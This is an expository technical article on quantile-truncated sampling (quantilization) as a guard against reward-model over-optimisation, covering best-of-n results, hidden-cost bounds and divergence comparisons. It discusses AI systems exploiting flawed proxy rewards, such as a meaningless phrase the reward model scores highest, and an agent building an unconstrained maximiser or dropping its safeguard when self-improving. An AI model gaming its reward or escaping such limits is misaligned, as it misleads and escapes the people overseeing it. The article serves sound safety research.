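# Quantile-truncated sampling: keeping only the high-reward tail of a reference model

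## The truncated policy and the problem it addresses

Quantile-truncated sampling is a way to choose an output when the score used to rank outputs is only roughly right. It starts with a model that already behaves tolerably, such as a language model trained on human examples. The system discards outputs that score below the model's top fraction q and returns a random draw from the rest. With q = 0.1, the user gets a typical output from the model's best-scoring tenth, which is usually not the highest-scoring output.

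Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015 under the name quantilization, as a design for powerful AI agents that would avoid extreme plans. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrived at the same rule while looking for a good way to choose among a language model's candidate answers. In both settings, a score can rank ordinary outputs well and still be badly wrong about a few unusual ones, and a system that searches for the highest score tends to find those.

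### Reference policy, proxy reward and true reward

In this literature, a policy is a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the distribution that outputs are drawn from before any selection. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), it is a language model after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to copy examples of good answers. For an agent that acts in the world, it could also be a distribution over the actions a person might take.

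The *true reward*, r*, measures how good an output is by the designers' own standards. They can rarely compute it, so they use a *proxy reward*, r̂, often the output of a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score any answer. Sriraman and Block question the true reward itself. If people only indicate which of two answers they prefer, the data determine only an order, and it is unclear in what sense a true number underlies that order. This hardly matters for a maths problem, where the answer is right or wrong. For an essay or a piece of advice, r* is an idealisation, but the argument needs something like it because the proxy can be wrong only relative to what it is meant to measure.

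Choosing outputs with a high proxy reward r̂ often also raises the true reward r*, up to a point. *Over-optimisation* means selecting so hard on r̂ that r* falls while r̂ still rises.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test questions from each of three small language models. The proxy was OASST-RM-2.1, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the true reward was whether the final answer was correct. Their selection method was best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n draws, so a larger n means harder selection. As n grew, the average proxy score of the chosen response kept climbing. Accuracy did not keep up:

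- With Llama-3.2-3B, the best of 256 was 0.51 percentage points less accurate than a single draw, although a smaller n had been about a third of a point better than a single draw.
- With Qwen3.5-4B, the best of 256 lost 1.50 points, and no n that they tried beat a single draw.
- With Gemma-2-2B, the best of 256 was still 4.23 points ahead, but a smaller n had gained at least 4.84.

These losses are modest, and they depend heavily on the proxy. When the same team replaced OASST with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, the best of 256 gained 15.92 points for Llama, 3.11 for Qwen and 23.71 for Gemma. So hard selection is not harmful in itself, but the proxy score rises even when performance falls, and a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when to stop.

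### Cutting at a quantile

Truncation limits the selection by fixing in advance how much of the reference policy must survive it. Fix a prompt, draw an output y from π_ref and note its proxy reward. Repeated draws trace out a distribution of scores. The threshold λ_q is the score that a draw reaches with probability exactly q:

P( r̂(y) ≥ λ_q ) = q, for y drawn from π_ref.

Statisticians call λ_q the (1 − q)-quantile of the proxy reward. For q = 0.1 it is the score below which nine draws in ten fall. The number q is the *kept fraction*, and the *truncated policy* π_q is the reference policy conditioned on reaching the threshold:

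π_q(y) = π_ref(y) / q, if r̂(y) ≥ λ_q

π_q(y) = 0, if r̂(y) < λ_q.

The surviving outputs had a total probability of q, so dividing by q brings the total back to one.

Suppose four possible outputs, A to D, have reference probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the proxy scores D highest, followed by C, B and A. At q = 0.2 the cut keeps C and D, whose probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, so C remains three times as likely as D. At q = 0.1 no threshold fits exactly, because D alone has too little probability and C and D together have too much. The usual convention is to keep all of D's probability and just enough of C's to reach 0.1, which gives each a probability of 0.5 after the cut. Outputs with tied scores at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. The handling of the threshold seldom matters for long texts with finely graded scores,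 but it does when the proxy is a plain pass or fail.

At q = 1, π_q equals π_ref, so the system imitates its reference model. As q shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. In the four-output case, only D, the highest-scoring output, remains at q = 0.05. Even then, the policy stays inside the support of π_ref, meaning the set of outputs to which π_ref gives positive probability, because zero divided by q is still zero. This is a weak restriction for a language model, since nearly every string has positive probability unless the sampling software removes some tokens. In practice, a q well above zero restrains the truncated policy, because no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π_ref.

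The cut depends only on the order of the scores, so it keeps the same outputs if every proxy reward is doubled or transformed by any other strictly increasing function. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, because their numerical scale is largely an artefact of training.

### A running example

Suppose the reference model has a probability of 0.001 of producing an *exploit*, an output with a very high proxy reward and a low true reward. For example, a reward model might give its highest score to any answer that contains a certain meaningless phrase. Assume that every exploit has a higher proxy reward than any other output and a true reward of 0. For all other outputs, the proxy reward equals the true reward, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

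A single draw from the reference policy then has a mean true reward of 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.50. At q = 0.1 the cut keeps all the exploits, since they head the ranking, together with the best 0.099 of the ordinary outputs. Exploits now make up 0.001/0.1 = 1% of what the system returns. The ordinary survivors lie between 0.901 and 1 and average 0.950, so the overall mean is 0.99 × 0.950 = 0.941. The same calculation for other cuts gives:

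| Kept fraction q | Exploits among outputs | Ordinary outputs that survive | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | all | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.901 to 1 | 0.941 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.991 to 1 | 0.896 |
| 0.001 | 100% | none | 0 |

The first tenfold cut is worthwhile because it nearly doubles the true reward, while exploits grow only from 0.1% to 1% of the samples. The second raises the true reward of the ordinary survivors only from 0.950 to 0.995, because it was already near its maximum, while exploits grow from 1% to 10%. After the third cut, only exploits remain. The mean proxy reward rises with every cut.

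The set-up is deliberately crude, with one kind of error that occurs only at the very top of the ranking. Schweisthal and colleagues used a less extreme version as a synthetic test. They gave eight poor actions a combined reference probability of 4% and inflated their scores. Compared with a single draw, picking the highest-scoring of eight draws raised the expected true reward by 0.071, while picking the highest-scoring of 256 lowered it by 0.388.

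*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives an intuition for why exploits should be rare under the reference policy when the same people supply both the behaviour and the reward. They may forget some possible failures when they write the reward down, but they ought not to overlook mistakes that they often make themselves. This assumption is plausible but can fail. If exploits had a reference probability of 0.05 in the example, half of all outputs at q = 0.1 would be exploits.

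### Top-p and quantile objectives

Many language-model systems already truncate, but by probability rather than reward. At each step, *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then draws the next token from that set. Quantile truncation instead removes answers the proxy ranks low, so it keeps even improbable answers if they score well.

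The p in top-p also doesn't correspond to q for whole answers, because top-p applies to each token. If it removed 5% of the probability at each of 100 successive tokens, the answers still possible would together have had only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the original probability. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, accordingly uses separate symbols for the model's own distribution and the distribution produced by sampling with top-p below 1. A developer can combine top-p with a quantile cut, but the reference policy is then the distribution after top-p, because the candidates are sampled from it.

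Decision theorists use quantiles for a different purpose. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) studies a person who judges each action by a chosen quantile of its uncertain outcomes instead of their average. For example, someone who goes by the median would take 50 for certain over a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, because the gamble's median is 0, even though its average is 400. Someone who goes by the lowest quantile follows the cautious rule of picking the action with the best worst case, while someone who goes by the highest picks the action with the highest possible outcome.

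In Rostek's model, a person compares actions by a given quantile of each action's possible outcomes and chooses the action with the highest value. The truncated policy instead applies the quantile to the whole range of outputs the reference policy might produce, and the system draws at random from those above it. In the running example, each output has one definite score, so every quantile of that score is the score itself, and a quantile maximiser would return an exploit every time.

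### Satisficing and Taylor's proposal

Taylor set out the rule in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, motivates the work with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, draws at random from the top few per cent of some distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, so it behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

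MIRI presented this as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means settling for any option above some minimum expected utility. A plain satisficer can still choose the highest-scoring option, and a well-known objection is that it might build a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer is more constrained because it must choose among high-scoring options in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. If that policy assigns very low probability to handing control to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the option scores. MIRI claims only that quantilization "can potentially" avoid the objection, and whether it does depends on how unlikely such actions are under the reference distribution.

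A satisficer that samples at random from all outputs above a fixed score threshold still differs from a quantilizer, because the threshold doesn't determine what share of outputs will pass. In the running example, about a tenth of the reference policy's outputs pass a threshold of 0.9, so it works about as well as q = 0.1. Raising the threshold slightly, to 0.999, leaves only two outputs in a thousand, and half of those are exploits. On another prompt, nearly all outputs might pass both thresholds, or none might. With a quantile cut, the designer sets the share directly, and the score threshold varies by prompt. The drawback is that the truncated policy always returns an answer, even on a prompt where the top tenth of answers is poor. With a fixed threshold, the system can abstain when no output passes.

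For years the proposal went mostly unimplemented. In December 2024, GreaterWrong's community wiki entry *Quantilization* still described it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Sriraman and Block, by contrast, recommend the rule partly because it is easy to implement. A language model now provides a reference policy that anyone with access can sample repeatedly, whereas Taylor's hypothetical agent first needed someone to specify a distribution over human actions.

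## The bound on hidden costs and what it assumes

Write c(y) for the *hidden cost* of an output y, a non-negative loss that the proxy reward leaves out:

r*(y) = r̂(y) − c(y), with c(y) ≥ 0.

For example, a reward model may give a fluent answer a high score despite a false claim in it. The harm from that claim is then part of c. The argument for truncation uses only the average of c under the reference policy.

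### The 1/q bound

The truncated policy gives no output more than 1/q times its reference probability. Multiplying both sides of π_q(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q by c(y) preserves the inequality, because c(y) is never negative. Adding up over all outputs then gives

E_q[c] = Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(y) c(y) = (1/q) E_ref[c],

where E_q and E_ref are averages under π_q and π_ref. That is the whole proof. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has at most 10 times the expected cost of its reference distribution, and one that samples from the top hundredth at most 100 times.

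The running example attains the bound. Suppose exploits have a proxy reward just above 1 and each now costs 100. The reference policy produces one with probability 0.001, so its expected cost is 0.1. At q = 0.1, exploits make up 1% of outputs and the expected cost is 1.0, exactly ten times as much, because the entire cost falls on outputs that truncation keeps. A cost that fell equally on every output would stay the same after truncation, and a cost that fell only on low-scoring outputs would disappear. The factor 1/q is therefore the worst case, but exploits produce it by definition because their proxy rewards are very high.

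The bound limits an average. An exploit that costs 100 still costs 100 when it occurs.

### Taylor's optimality result

Taylor proved that no other rule offers the same protection and earns more proxy reward. If a policy π has an expected hidden cost at most 1/q times that of the reference policy for every non-negative cost function, then the mean proxy reward of π is no higher than that of π_q.

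The proof first turns the condition on costs into a cap on probabilities. Suppose one output y has cost 1 and all others have cost 0. The expected cost is then π(y) under the new policy and π_ref(y) under the reference policy, so the condition requires π(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q. The condition must hold for every cost function, so the same cap applies to every output, and π can never return an output that the reference policy never produces.

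It remains to find the policy with the highest mean proxy reward under these caps. This is a small linear programme, and the solution is to fill the highest-scoring outputs up to their caps until the probability runs out, which gives π_q. To check this, compare π_q with any other policy π that respects the caps:

Σ [π_q(y) − π(y)] × [r̂(y) − λ_q] ≥ 0.

Above the threshold λ_q, π_q is at its cap, so neither bracket is negative. Below it, π_q is zero, so neither bracket is positive. At the threshold, the second bracket is zero. So every term is at least zero. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so the λ_q terms cancel, which leaves E_q[r̂] ≥ E_π[r̂].

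The four outputs A to D have reference probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A system that always returns C multiplies C's probability by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, so its worst-case cost factor is also about 6.7. Truncation at q = 0.15 has the same worst case, but a third of the time it returns D, which scores higher than C.

The difference is much larger for long texts. Any particular answer has a tiny reference probability, so a rule that always returns one fixed answer has an enormous worst-case factor. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies this to methods that add a bonus for resembling human demonstrations to the proxy reward and then choose the single action with the highest total. As the set of actions approaches a continuum, each action's reference probability approaches zero, and the method's possible loss grows without limit.

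The rule's protection against hidden costs depends on its randomness. An agent that maximises ordinary expected reward never gains by randomising, since a mixture of options is optimal only if each option in it is. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a mathematical essay on LessWrong, describes an agent that can gain, because it judges a whole distribution by the worst case over a set of possible reward functions. A single action does badly if some function in the set drops sharply at that action, while a mixture spreads the risk. Quantilization is a special case of this approach.

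Much of the argument for π_q depends on the premise that designers know nothing about the cost except its average. Suppose the developers in the running example learned that the errors lie in the top 0.1% of scores. They could discard those outputs and keep the next tenth, with the same tenfold cap on probabilities, and the mean true reward would be 0.95 with no exploits. Taylor's theorem would still be correct, since this policy earns slightly less proxy reward than π_q, but nobody with that information would want π_q. The theorem's guarantee holds for every possible cost function, including ones that no classifier could learn to recognise, and real costs are probably more regular.

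### Choosing the kept fraction

Let k be the mean hidden cost under the reference policy, and let q be the fraction kept. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set q from a risk budget b, the largest expected overestimate the designers will accept. The smallest q that satisfies the bound k/q ≤ b is k/b. With k = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the system can keep just the top fifth. If b is smaller than k, no q meets the budget, because even the full reference policy exceeds it.

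A designer without a fixed budget can choose q to maximise the guaranteed true reward,

G(q) = E_q[r̂] − k/q.

In the running example the proxy reward is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the top fraction q averages about 1 − q/2 and the best cut is q = √(2k). In the original version an exploit had a true reward of 0, so its cost was about 1 and k was 0.001. The formula then gives q ≈ 0.045 and a guaranteed true reward of about 0.96. If each exploit has a cost of 100 instead, k is 0.1 and the best cut is much looser, at q ≈ 0.45, with a guarantee of 0.55. With the same k, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would be −0.05, well below the 0.40 that the reference policy achieves without selection.

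For other distributions of scores, the threshold that maximises G can be found by adjusting it until reference draws exceed it by k on average, counting draws below it as zero. The guaranteed true reward then equals the threshold. In the case just given, q is 0.45, and the threshold and the guaranteed reward are both 0.55. If returning nothing would be worth more than this guarantee, the system should abstain.

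Both methods need a figure for k, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate it or choose the acceptable risk. They also worry that people will be tempted to keep tightening the cut, because performance will seem to improve while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Under the formula for G, a team that believes k is 0.001 when it is really 0.1 would choose q = 0.045 and expect at least 0.96, but the actual floor would be about −1.26.

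### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey considers the case where the proxy omits benefits as well as costs. In his *robust reward problem*, the true reward is the sum of an explicit reward, which the system can compute, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. The system also has demonstrations, which serve as the reference policy here. Carey calls them *k-adequate* if the average of I over them is at least −k. He scores each strategy by its lowest mean true reward across all implicit rewards that meet this condition.

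The table gives these guaranteed values for k = 0.1. The proxy reward is evenly spread between 0 and 1, except in the last row, where it runs only from 0.4 to 0.6. "No floor" means the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

| Hidden effects | Imitation | q = 0.4 | q = 0.1 | Maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never positive, losses unlimited | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.05 | no floor |
| Losses at most 0.3, benefits unlimited | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
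| Unlimited both ways | 0.40 | no floor | no floor | no floor |
| Never positive, losses unlimited, proxy nearly flat | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.41 | no floor |

The top row is Taylor's case, where hidden effects can only be negative, and the q that maximises G gives the best guarantee. Carey extends the result to allow hidden benefits of up to some limit h. This lowers the guarantee by a further (1/q − 1) × h, because hidden benefits on the discarded outputs can offset larger losses on the surviving ones in the reference average. For the evenly spread proxy, the best q becomes √(2(k + h)). With k = 0.1 and h = 0.4, this equals 1, so the system should keep everything.

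Small hidden benefits of this kind are common. A doctor who answers a question about headaches may add a line about which symptoms need urgent attention. If that line doesn't raise the reward model's score, truncation can make it rarer, and a bound on hidden costs will not include the loss.

If instead hidden losses have a limit L and hidden benefits have none, either imitation or maximisation gives the best guarantee, depending on L. Maximisation guarantees the highest proxy reward minus L, and imitation guarantees the average proxy reward minus k. A truncated policy can lose the full L on everything it returns, just as maximisation can, but it earns less proxy reward. For instance, at q = 0.4 and L = 0.3, a hidden loss of 0.3 on every surviving output lowers the reference average by 0.12, and a hidden benefit of 0.033 on each discarded output brings it back to the permitted −0.1. In the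 table's example, imitation gives a better guarantee than maximisation once L exceeds 0.6.

Carey's proof for this case shows that a strategy's worst case is at most a weighted average of these two guarantees. No strategy can therefore beat the larger one, which is enough for his conclusion. The theorem as printed goes further and bounds every strategy's worst case by both guarantees. That can't be right, since imitation attains its own guarantee even when maximisation's is lower.

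His conclusion also depends on unlimited hidden benefits. If there are none and losses are still limited to L, the worst loss after truncation is the smaller of k/q and L. Maximisation still has the better guarantee at L = 0.3, but at L = 0.6 it guarantees only 0.40, while truncation at q = 0.4 guarantees 0.55. Truncation can therefore be worthwhile when losses are limited, provided the limit is high compared with the available proxy reward.

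When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference model limits the expected harm, because any other policy makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Suppose two outputs each have a reference probability of 0.01, one with a hidden effect of −1,000 and the other with +1,000, so they cancel on average. If a cut at q = 0.1 keeps the harmful output and drops the beneficial one, the expected hidden effect is −100, and larger effects would make it worse without limit. Taylor recognised this weakness and, as MIRI reports, showed that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

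A nearly flat proxy also favours imitation, even when hidden effects are only negative, because selection can raise the score only a little and still multiplies the possible cost. If the scores are evenly spread over a range of width w, the best cut is √(2k/w), which reaches 1 when w = 2k. In the last row, w is 0.2 and k is 0.1, so the designers should leave the reference policy alone. If k is zero, the reference policy produces no costly outputs, and the system can safely take the best-scoring output that it ever produces.

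Taylor's case reasonably approximates a coding assistant whose user reads each answer before running it, since an answer can't be much better than its test results and user rating indicate but can be much worse. An agent that negotiates contracts or manages a company is closer to the case where effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. Its ordinary decisions have large consequences that no score measures, some of them good, and truncation can lose the good ones.

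### How safe the reference policy has to be

The bound compares the truncated policy with the reference policy, so it is useful only if the reference policy's expected cost is very small. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy. At q = 0.01, it could occur as often as once in ten thousand outputs. A service that answers a million requests a day would go from about one catastrophe a day to as many as a hundred.

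Testing is a slow way to rule this out. A million reference draws have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure entirely. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/p draws without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Suppose the tester wants to use the bound to show that the truncated policy fails less than once in a million outputs at q = 0.01. The tester must then show that the reference policy fails less than once in a hundred million, which takes about 300 million draws without a failure. Testing the truncated outputs directly would take only three million inspections and would not use the bound.

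One participant in the discussion below *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argues that someone has to run an agent many times to learn that it is acceptably safe on average, and that those runs will include its most dangerous behaviour. This is less of a problem for a language model whose answers a person can read before anyone acts on them, but an agent that acts directly in the world can do harm during the test.

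Proposals for quantilizers often avoid the problem by using human behaviour as the reference, because its long record gives designers a rough idea of how often people cause disasters. Imitating people raises two opposing difficulties.

A very accurate imitator may leave little to select from. If it predicts with 99% confidence that a person would take a certain action, all the alternatives share 1%. At q = 0.1, the truncated policy still takes the usual action at least 90% of the time, even if every alternative scores higher. To avoid that action altogether, q must be 0.01 or less, which raises the cost bound at least a hundredfold. A possible remedy is to vary the situation the imitator sees and collect the different choices it predicts. The designers could, for example, reorder a list of options or suppose that the person had just thought of a random word. This probably works for most decisions,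 but it fails when the variation affects the right choice. For instance, changing the room temperature would distort a decision about whether to wear a jacket. The designers would also have to re-estimate k for the widened distribution.

Less accurate imitators produce more varied outputs, but some of that variety comes from their own mistakes. Suppose a model copies a person's answers 99% of the time and produces strange text the other 1%. A developer who trains the model to assign high probability to human answers will hardly notice, because the strange text raises the average loss by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per answer, while the total loss for a long answer can run into the hundreds. If the proxy ranks the strange text highest, truncation at q = 0.01 returns only strange text. More generally, if an output is R times as likely from the imitator as from the person, truncation can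 make it R/q times as likely as it would be from the person. For outputs that the person would never produce, there is no limit relative to the person's behaviour, and the person's good record provides little evidence about them.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) doubts that quantilizing a learned generative model brings much advantage. He argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that the procedure uses a lot of resources for what it gains. The bound supports the concern about danger, because lowering q allows both more selection and more cost. But gains and risks need not grow at the same rate. In the original running example, the first tenfold cut raised the true reward and the second lowered it. Jermyn's objection is therefore strongest for tight cuts and for base models that already have a high mean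 cost.

The reference policy also has to stay the same once people know about the selection. Suppose a school hires at random from the applicants whose former pupils scored in the top tenth on a test. This works well while few teachers drill their pupils for the test. Once teachers learn how the school hires, more of them will drill, and the share of misleadingly high scores will rise. The bound still holds for the new pool of applicants, but the old estimate of k no longer applies.

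The protection against delegating to a maximiser also requires a reference policy that makes such plans rare. A participant in the *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* discussion points out that this is hard to ensure. A simple distribution over plans doesn't clearly separate those that create optimisers from those that don't, so plans that create optimisers may fill most of the top fraction on a difficult task. Demski and Garrabrant raise the related concern that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilization rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

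### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a weak maximiser. Keeping a fraction q of the possibilities takes log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 6.6 at q = 0.01. According to the objection, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximiser that must describe its strategy in that many bits, plus a constant number of extra bits. If so, anyone who thinks a powerful system would still be unsafe when restricted to a short message should have the same doubts about quantilizers.

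Suppose a maximiser may choose any strategy that an n-bit program can specify. If the reference distribution generates programs at random, each n-bit program has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. The maximiser's chosen program is then probable enough that a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can produce a long, reproducible list of draws from the reference distribution. About one draw in 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the maximiser can specify a strategy as good as the quantilizer's by giving its position in the list, which takes about n bits.

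Both halves concern the proxy reward, but the two designs can still differ in the bound on hidden costs. The claim that a quantilizer matches the maximiser's top choice depends on a reference distribution that gives short programs a high probability, and a model of human behaviour need not do that. Suppose a meaningless phrase takes 20 bits to specify and the reward model wrongly gives it a high score. The phrase turns up about once in a million random strings, but a fluent language model might write it once in 10¹² answers. A maximiser limited to 20 bits returns it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰ returns it at most about once in a million answers.

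The bound also holds for a limited maximiser whose options are 2ⁿ fresh draws from the reference policy. It can return an output y only if y appears among the draws, which happens with probability at most 2ⁿ × π_ref(y). Its output probabilities therefore have the same cap as those of a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ, and its expected hidden cost has the same bound. How dangerous the choice is depends on where the options come from as well as on the number of bits.

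The objection still applies to hard tasks. Suppose a person would come up with a working plan for an ambitious project only once in a billion attempts. Finding such a plan takes about 30 bits of selection, and the bound then allows a billion times the reference policy's hidden cost. No one has measured a reference policy's safety that precisely, so the guarantee is nearly useless for such a project. For a task that the reference model already does well once in ten or twenty attempts, three or four bits are enough, and the hidden cost can grow at most twentyfold.

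## The divergence that truncation controls

Methods that select outputs by proxy reward usually limit how far the new policy may move from the reference policy, but they measure that distance differently. Training methods for language models mostly use the KL divergence, an average of the logarithm of the density ratio. Truncation instead limits the largest density ratio. The two limits differ most for outputs that are rare under the reference policy and score very high, where exploits are found.

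### Maximising under a cap

Taylor's theorem starts from hidden costs and arrives at a cap on the density ratio. One can also start from the cap. Let M = 1/q and look for the policy π that solves

maximise Σ π(y) r̂(y), subject to π(y) ≤ M × π_ref(y) for every output y.

As in Taylor's proof, the solution is to fill the highest-scoring outputs up to their caps, which gives π_q.

A Lagrange multiplier gives the same answer and a useful formula. Charge a price λ for each unit of probability, so that an output earns r̂(y) − λ per unit. The optimiser then fills every output that scores above λ and gives nothing to those below it. The probabilities add up to one when the price is the threshold λ_q, and the mean proxy reward is

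E_q[r̂] = λ_q + (1/q) × E_ref[(r̂ − λ_q)₊],

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In the running example at q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.901 and the other term is 0.050, which gives a mean proxy reward of 0.951.

### A penalty in place of the cap

Sriraman and Block obtain the truncated policy from a penalty. They measure distance with the E_M-divergence, which averages the excess of the density ratio over M:

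E_M(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − M)₊].

The divergence adds up the probability that π gives to outputs in excess of M times their reference probability. In the earlier example with four outputs, D has a reference probability of 0.05. If M = 5, D's cap is 0.25, so a policy that always returns D exceeds it by 0.75, and the divergence is 0.75. The divergence is zero exactly when the policy stays within the cap for every output. It also equals the smallest amount of probability that would have to move between outputs to bring the policy within the cap.

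Their Lemma 1 assumes that all scores lie between 0 and some maximum R_max. The truncated policy with q = 1/M then maximises

E_π[r̂] − R_max × E_M(π‖π_ref).

If a policy has any excess probability, we can move a small amount ε of that excess to an output that is still below its cap. The mean proxy reward falls by at most ε × R_max, because no two scores differ by more than R_max. The penalty falls by exactly ε × R_max. The move therefore never lowers the objective, and repeating it removes all the excess. This leaves the capped problem, which truncation solves.

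With a weight β above R_max, the solution is the same. Below R_max, Sriraman and Block remark only that it can grow more complicated, but the conditions in their proof show what happens. Truncation remains optimal as long as

β ≥ r̂_max − λ_q,

where r̂_max is the highest score of any output. The weight has to cover only the spread of scores within the kept fraction, which can be much less than R_max. If β is smaller than this spread, it pays to break the cap at the very top. The optimal policy then fills the outputs within β of the highest score up to their caps and gives all the remaining probability to the highest-scoring output.

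In the running example at q = 0.1, the kept scores run from 0.901 to just above 1, so a weight slightly above 0.1 is enough to yield the truncated policy, with 1% exploits. A higher weight does no harm, but one that is too low removes most of the protection. At a weight of 0.05, ordinary outputs scoring above 0.95 reach the cap and take about half of the probability, the exploits take the other half, and the mean true reward drops from 0.941 to 0.49. This matters to a developer who wants to use the divergence as a training penalty, whereas cutting directly at the quantile requires no weight.

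### What truncation fixes

The density ratio of the truncated policy to the reference model takes only two values, 1/q on the kept outputs and 0 on the rest. Any divergence that averages a function of this ratio therefore depends only on q, not on the prompt, the model or the scores.

The *Rényi divergence* of order α is log(E_ref[wᵅ])/(α − 1), where w is the density ratio. A higher order gives large ratios more weight. Under truncation, E_ref[wᵅ] is q × (1/q)ᵅ, so the divergence is log(1/q) for every positive order. This includes the KL divergence, which is the limit at order 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is the divergence at infinite order.

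The table gives the main measures. The last column shows how often a policy could return exploits if its only restriction were to match the truncated policy's value in that row. It assumes that exploits have a reference probability of 0.001, as in the running example.

| Distance from π_ref | Truncated policy | At q = 0.1 | Highest possible share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1/q | 10 | 1% |
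| E_M-divergence | max(0, 1 − Mq) | 0 for M = 10; 0.5 for M = 5 | 1% for M = 10 |
| χ²-divergence | 1/q − 1 | 9 | 9.6% |
| KL divergence | log(1/q) | 2.30, or 3.32 bits | 43% |
| Rényi divergence, any positive order | log(1/q) | 2.30 | 1% at infinite order, more at lower orders |
| Total variation | 1 − q | 0.9 | 90% |
| KL divergence in reverse, from π_ref to π_q | infinite | infinite | no limit |

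The χ²-divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. Some authors multiply it by ½, which would make the entry 4.5. Total variation is the share of probability that has moved.

The KL row shows that limiting an average can be a weak restriction. Raising exploits from 0.1% to 43% of outputs multiplies their probability by about 430, but KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 6.1, and weights it by 43%. All other outputs become somewhat less likely, which lowers the total slightly, to 2.30. The bound on hidden costs requires a limit on the largest ratio, which a KL divergence of 2.30 doesn't imply.

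These values assume that the cut falls exactly at q. If the threshold splits an output, the divergences are slightly lower. With outputs A to D at q = 0.1, the truncated policy returns C and D with probability 1/2 each, and its KL divergence is 1.75.

The KL divergence of a truncated policy is at most log(1/q), so nobody has to estimate it. For trained models, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, warn that developers must estimate the divergence from limited samples, and that a training procedure which optimises against the estimate may exploit its errors. They also found that models differed widely in the length of their answers in ways that the estimated divergence did not reflect. The limit for truncation does not reflect such differences either. A system that kept the worst-scoring tenth of answers would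 have the same entries in the table as one that kept the best-scoring tenth, and so would one whose proxy simply prefers long answers.

### A step, a line and an exponential

Gui and colleagues place most alignment methods in one family, where each policy multiplies the reference probabilities by a non-decreasing function of the score and then rescales the results to sum to one. For truncation this is a step function, while other penalties produce functions with other shapes.

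A KL penalty with weight β leads to the exponential tilt:

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r̂/β)].

To check that this is optimal, write out the KL divergence from any policy π to π_tilt and rearrange:

E_π[r̂] − β × KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π_tilt).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π_tilt.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a χ² penalty instead, with the factor of ½ in their definition. The optimal density ratio is then a clipped line:

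π_χ(y) = π_ref(y) × (r̂(y) − λ)₊ / β.

The scores of reference draws exceed the offset λ by β on average, counting draws below λ as zero. The best truncation threshold in the analysis of hidden costs met the same condition, with the mean cost k in place of β. The two policies therefore discard the same outputs when β = k. Truncation scales the probabilities of all remaining outputs by the same factor, while the χ² policy scales each one in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold.

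To compare the shapes, suppose that the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and set the strength of each method so that its KL divergence is 2.30. This takes q = 0.1 for truncation, β = 0.0074 for the χ² policy and β = 0.037 for the tilt. The density ratios are then:

| Score | Truncation | χ² policy | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
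| 0.99 | 10 | 15.1 | 20.7 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 16.5 | 27.2 |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0.963 |

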